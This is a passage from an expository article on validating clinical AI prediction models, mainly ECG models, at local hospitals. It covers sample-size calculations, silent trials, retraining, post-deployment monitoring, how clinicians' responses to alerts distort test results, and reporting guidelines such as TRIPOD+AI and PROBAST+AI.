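*Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022), published ten months before the letter, proposed choosing test data that match the population and setting in which a hospital will use the model. Its example is T-MACS, a model developed in Manchester that predicts heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. Tests at other Manchester hospitals are informative if the model will be used in Manchester. A London hospital needs its own test, and results from Australia and New Zealand give little evidence of how well the model would work in either city. For use across the UK, researchers should test the model at many UK hospitals. If the results vary little between them, hospitals that took no part can also have some confidence in the model.

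Some hospitals have too little data for a test of their own. Sperrin and colleagues advise them to use results from elsewhere but to describe the "validation gap", meaning the differences between the tested patients and their own. The hospitals can then reweight the data from the tested patients to reduce these differences.

Youssef and colleagues object that nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still differ in workflow and equipment. The methods described earlier for comparing patient groups partly answer the first objection. The second is harder, because comparing ages and diagnoses wouldn't reveal an incompatible ECG filter.

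Sperrin and colleagues also argue that a model used only at the hospital that developed it may not need an outside test if the internal test is large and thorough. Skipping the outside test is risky for ECG networks, because they can pass every internal test by relying on an artifact from one clinic's machines. A test at another hospital might reveal this reliance years before the clinic replaces those machines.

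Tests at other hospitals also save effort, because a few of them can reveal that a model depends on a quirk of the hospital that built it. Without them, every hospital that considers the model has to find the fault for itself. Van Calster and colleagues would find good, consistent results from tens of varied locations reassuring, but still recommend a local test before use. They are less keen on journals demanding a single external validation, since researchers might report only a site where the model did well.

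### How many patients a local test needs

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give this formula for the number of patients needed to estimate sensitivity:

$$N=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times(1-\text{sensitivity})}{\text{SE}^2\times\text{prevalence}}$$

They generally suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1, or five percentage points either side of the estimate. That requires a standard error of at most 0.05/1.96, or 0.0255. For an expected sensitivity of 85%, the hospital needs 0.85 × 0.15/0.0255², or about 196 patients with the condition.

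At a prevalence of 8%, a hospital needs about 2,450 patients to find 196 cases. If it pairs 200 ECGs a month with echocardiograms, that takes about a year. At 0.6%, the prevalence in the Russian sample, it needs over 32,000 patients, which would take more than 13 years at the same rate.

A hospital with a large archive can test a model faster by selecting 196 past cases and a similar number of patients without the condition. This sample can be used to measure sensitivity and specificity, but the positive predictive value and calibration need correcting because the hospital deliberately chose a group in which about half the patients have the condition.

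The figure of 196 is close to an older rule of thumb. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) recommend at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) accept such rules only as a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely the model's outputs are spread. They calculate the sample size needed for each performance measure and use the largest.

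The worked example is a model for patients with COVID-19, 43% of whom got worse in hospital. The table compares it with an ECG model with an AUROC of 0.92 and a prevalence of 8%. The ECG column uses the same formulas and assumes that the log-odds follow bell curves of equal width. Both sensitivity figures assume a sensitivity of 85%.

| Measure | Width of 95% interval | COVID-19 model: patients (events) | ECG model: patients (cases) |
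|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.1 | 347 (149) | about 430 (34) |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | 949 (408) | about 1,500 (120) |
| Sensitivity | 0.1 | 456 (196) | 2,450 (196) |

The size of the COVID-19 study depends on calibration, and that of the ECG study on sensitivity. If researchers planned the ECG study around the AUROC alone, they could stop at 34 cases, but sensitivity would then have a margin of error of 12 points. They also need extra patients because the software may reject some ECGs. If it rejects 13%, as in the US test of the Mayo-derived product, they need about 2,800 patients to get 2,450 usable recordings.

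A small hospital might find only 50 cases, giving a margin of about 10 points. Outside tests can make up some of the difference. Suppose tests at many similar hospitals show an average sensitivity of 85%, with a standard deviation of 4 points between hospitals. The local standard error is about 5 points. Combining the two sources gives

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/4^2+1/5^2}}\approx 3.1\ \text{points}$$

and a margin of about 6 points, roughly what 130 local cases would give. So outside tests can reduce the amount of local evidence a hospital needs, but only if it resembles the hospitals in those tests.

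### Running the model unseen

A silent trial, in which treating staff don't see the model's output, lets a hospital collect local evidence without affecting care. At Stanford, the *DEPLOYR* system stores each prediction with the patient's identifier and the time, and a scheduled program later looks up the outcome. For low ejection fraction, the program would look for an echocardiogram, so patients who never have one would have no label, as in EchoNext's silent trial.

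In Toronto, Kwong and colleagues ran silent trials of a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. In the first silent trial, from August to December 2020, the AUROC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney.

The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger and more often had the problem on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the affected side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the model was trained on JPEGs and the new images were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets of images. Because the retraining used images from the first silent trial, they ran a second one with unseen patients, where the AUROC was about 0.91.

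*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* points out that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month trial with 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The model predicted length of stay, which is known within days or weeks for most patients.

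### Testing the same hospital again

The first local test of an unchanged model is an independent-site validation. If the hospital then adjusts the model with its own data, as Youssef and colleagues recommend, it becomes one of the hospitals that developed the model, so each later test there is a temporal validation.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that the AUROC of a fixed model for predicting which children would be admitted fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its calibration error roughly quadrupled. With weekly retraining, the AUROC fell only to 0.838 and calibration improved. Monthly retraining did almost as well. But if a hospital retrains every week, its tests evaluate the retraining procedure as much as any single model, and a faulty new version can enter use between tests.

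Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% significance level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, call for statistical tests that need few labels, with separate tests for changes in the data and changes in performance. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

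Some methods can detect model failures without labels. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) discusses tracking disagreement between models on new patients. This can give a warning months before outcomes are known, but the hospital still needs those outcomes to measure sensitivity.

### When doctors act on the alerts

Doctors who see a prediction may act on it and change the patient's outcome. Suppose a model flags 200 of 1,000 patients as high risk. If doctors didn't see the flags, 60 of those 200 patients and 40 of the other 800 would have the predicted event. The table compares this case with two ways doctors might respond to the flags.

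| | Doctors don't see the output | Flagged patients gain an effective treatment | Flagged patients lose an effective treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among 200 flagged | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Events among 800 others | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% | 69% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% | 45% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

(The AUROC uses only whether the model flagged each patient and counts ties as half.)

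The AUROC falls when using the model prevents 30 events and rises when using it causes 30. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC would therefore abandon it when it helped patients and keep it when it harmed them.

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that reserves radiotherapy for the cancer patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, which makes the model's predictions look even more accurate.

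van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors use it has not changed outcomes. If the treatments had worked, the original risks would now be wrong. Repeated local tests therefore need to record who received treatment as well as who had the event.

An alert can change who gets a scan, but not whether a patient had a low ejection fraction when the ECG was recorded. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 patients with the condition. If doctors scan 60% of both the flagged and the missed patients, the sensitivity measured among scanned patients is 80%. If alerts lead them to scan 95% of the flagged patients and 40% of the missed ones, it rises to about 90%, even though the model still misses 20 of the 100 patients.

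The altered records can also enter the next version's training data. Family doctors in Scotland already see scores from a model that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* raises the possibility that doctors' responses to these scores affect the data used to train its successor.

In a silent trial before launch, clinicians don't see the alerts, so the alerts can't affect outcomes. After launch, a hospital can withhold alerts for a random group of patients and compare the two groups. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation* (Kaur, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of ECG alerts for abnormal potassium. Among patients correctly flagged as having high potassium, treatment within three hours rose from 41.6% to 69.1%. The overall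 rate of treatment for high potassium barely differed (8.0% against 7.7%), perhaps partly because the alerts caught only 52% of high-potassium cases.

Faster treatment is good for patients but could distort a later test of the model. If a blood sample is taken after treatment has begun, the potassium may already be normal, and a correct alert would count as a false one.

### What the guidelines ask for

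For all these tests, the TRIPOD+AI guidance covers what researchers should report, and the PROBAST+AI guidance, published in 2025, helps readers judge whether a study's results are biased.

In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to give the setting and dates of their data and to describe how the test data differ from the development data. Researchers must also justify their sample size. *powerROC* (2025), a web tool for calculating sample size, was built to help them do this.

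PROBAST+AI has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. If one of these areas has a high risk of bias, the whole evaluation is rated at high risk of bias, as *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* explains.

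The tool has a separate rating for applicability, based on whether the participants, predictors and outcome fit the reader's question. This is close to targeted validation. For example, a carefully run test on a random sample of healthy adults could have a low risk of bias but be of little use to a heart failure clinic.

### How often researchers test beyond the original data

Kaur and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of ECG models for potassium. Only 15 went beyond development and internal testing:

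| Furthest stage reached | Studies |
|---|---|
| Development only | 7 |
| Internal validation | 11 |
| External or temporal validation | 10 |
| Prospective validation | 3 |
| Monitoring or effect on care | 2 |

The review doesn't separate external from temporal validation, so the number of models tested at another hospital could be well below 15. A prospective study could also have taken place at the hospital that built the model.

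Kaur and colleagues judged only four of the studies to be at low overall risk of bias and six to be at high risk. The other 23 were unclear, mostly because the papers left out details such as how researchers split their data or chose thresholds. Several small studies reported accuracies of 96–98%, but on artificially balanced or augmented data. Larger, more representative groups gave AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.92. (Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, so the size of that gap means little.)

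Evidence is also scarce for products already cleared for sale. HealthDay (2026) reports an analysis by Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness. These figures cover every kind of AI medical device, and a device without a registered trial may still have passed retrospective tests at other hospitals.
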